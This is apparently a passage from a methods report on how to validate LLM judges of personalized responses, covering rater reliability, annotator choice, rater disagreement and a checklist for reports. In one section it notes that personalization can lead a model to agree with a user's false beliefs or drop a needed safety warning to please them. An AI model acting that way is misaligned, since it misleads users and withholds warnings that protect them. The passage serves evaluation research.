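A correction can only be as good as the verdicts it treats as true. As with majority votes, averaging several people's ratings makes the target easier to predict. In *Puda* (2026), a study of personal data and personalization, one rater's scores for preference match had a reliability of 0.47, while the average of eight raters had a reliability of 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a correlation of 0.53 with that average. Those reliabilities imply that its correlation with a single rater would be only about 0.39.

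Pooling people's ratings can also make a judge look better than individual people. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, had 36 people and several judges rate how well advertisements fit the surrounding text. The GPT-5 judge tracked the group's average better than 29 of the 36 people did. A persona judge, however, has to predict how one particular user would rate a response.

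He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much of such an advantage is real. They reanalysed three software benchmarks in which three to nine people had rated each item. The usual method compares the judge with the median rating but compares people with one another, and individual ratings are harder to match than a median. To make the comparison fairer, they compared each person with the median of the others. By this standard, the best judge from each original study did worse than people overall.

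Some judges still seemed to beat people on the items where raters disagreed most, and so did a person whom the researchers put in the judge's place on the code summaries. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will look inconsistent and that anyone outside the group will look better by comparison. When each user rates only their own responses, the baseline has to be that user's consistency on repeated pairs, because there are no other raters.

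A judge's measured accuracy also depends on who the human raters are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had compared the same responses. When the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups still picked opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. Three judges all agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so a developer could raise a judge's apparent accuracy by hiring crowdworkers instead of experts. The choice of raters didn't change the ranking of the six models in the data, but Jha estimates that it would change at least one model's position in a ranking of ten 86% of the time.

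Individual raters can differ even more. Wang and colleagues checked their judge against six annotators who followed the same guidelines. The judge agreed with one annotator 70.6% of the time and with another 97.1% on whether a personalized response had narrowed the range of useful answers. These figures are rough because they come from only 34 items, but a study that used just one of the six annotators could have reported either.

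### Weighing the gain against lost safety behaviour

Personalization can make a model agree with false beliefs or omit a warning, so a developer may have to decide whether the gain from personalization is worth the loss. If the measured gain is inflated, the developer may accept a loss that outweighs the real gain.

Suppose the personalized system in the 200-pair example gives a needed safety warning 93% of the time, compared with 96% for the generic one. The developer will accept losing one percentage point of warnings for every 10 points of net preference, which is the share of pairs the personalized response wins minus the share it doesn't. The judge's figures give a net preference of 70 − 30 = 40 points, which allows a loss of up to 4 points, so the developer launches the system. The corrected figures give 57 − 43 = 14 points, which allows a loss of only 1.4. Even the top of the corrected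 interval, about 27 points, allows a loss of only about 2.7, which is less than the actual loss of 3.

The two errors can also have the same cause. If a judge treats agreement with the user as fit, a response that drops a warning to please the user raises the measured gain and lowers safety. Someone who knows the subject should therefore provide the safety figure, and if a judge provides it, that judge needs its own validation sample. Setting the exchange rate before seeing the results makes it harder to adjust the rate to suit them. For some losses, such as a missing allergy warning, no gain in preference should make up for the loss.

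### What a report should contain

- Whose verdict the score predicts, what counts as a win, and how ties and abstentions count.
- The judge's model and version, its full prompt, everything it knew about the user, and its output format. In one of Jha's tests, changing only the format altered more than half of a judge's verdicts.
- Which models wrote the personas and the responses.
- The judge's raw win rate and average score difference, next to the corrected figures and the name of the correction.
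- The number of users, pairs per user and systems in the validation sample, how the developer chose them, and how many verdicts quality checks removed.
- Whether any of those verdicts also helped to choose or tune the judge.
- For each system, the full table of user and judge verdicts, with a and b and their margins of error.
- An interval for every corrected figure that accounts for the validation sample and for repeated verdicts from the same user.
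- How often users repeated their own verdicts.
- Who the raters were, whether they rated responses to their own prompts, and their individual verdicts if they consent to publication.
- The results of the bias tests, including the four-version test for explicit mentions.
- Separate results for groups of users whose needs differ, with the number of users in each.
- Changes in accuracy and safety behaviour, as separate figures beside the gain.
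- The users' verdicts alone as the main result, if a − b is close to zero for any system.
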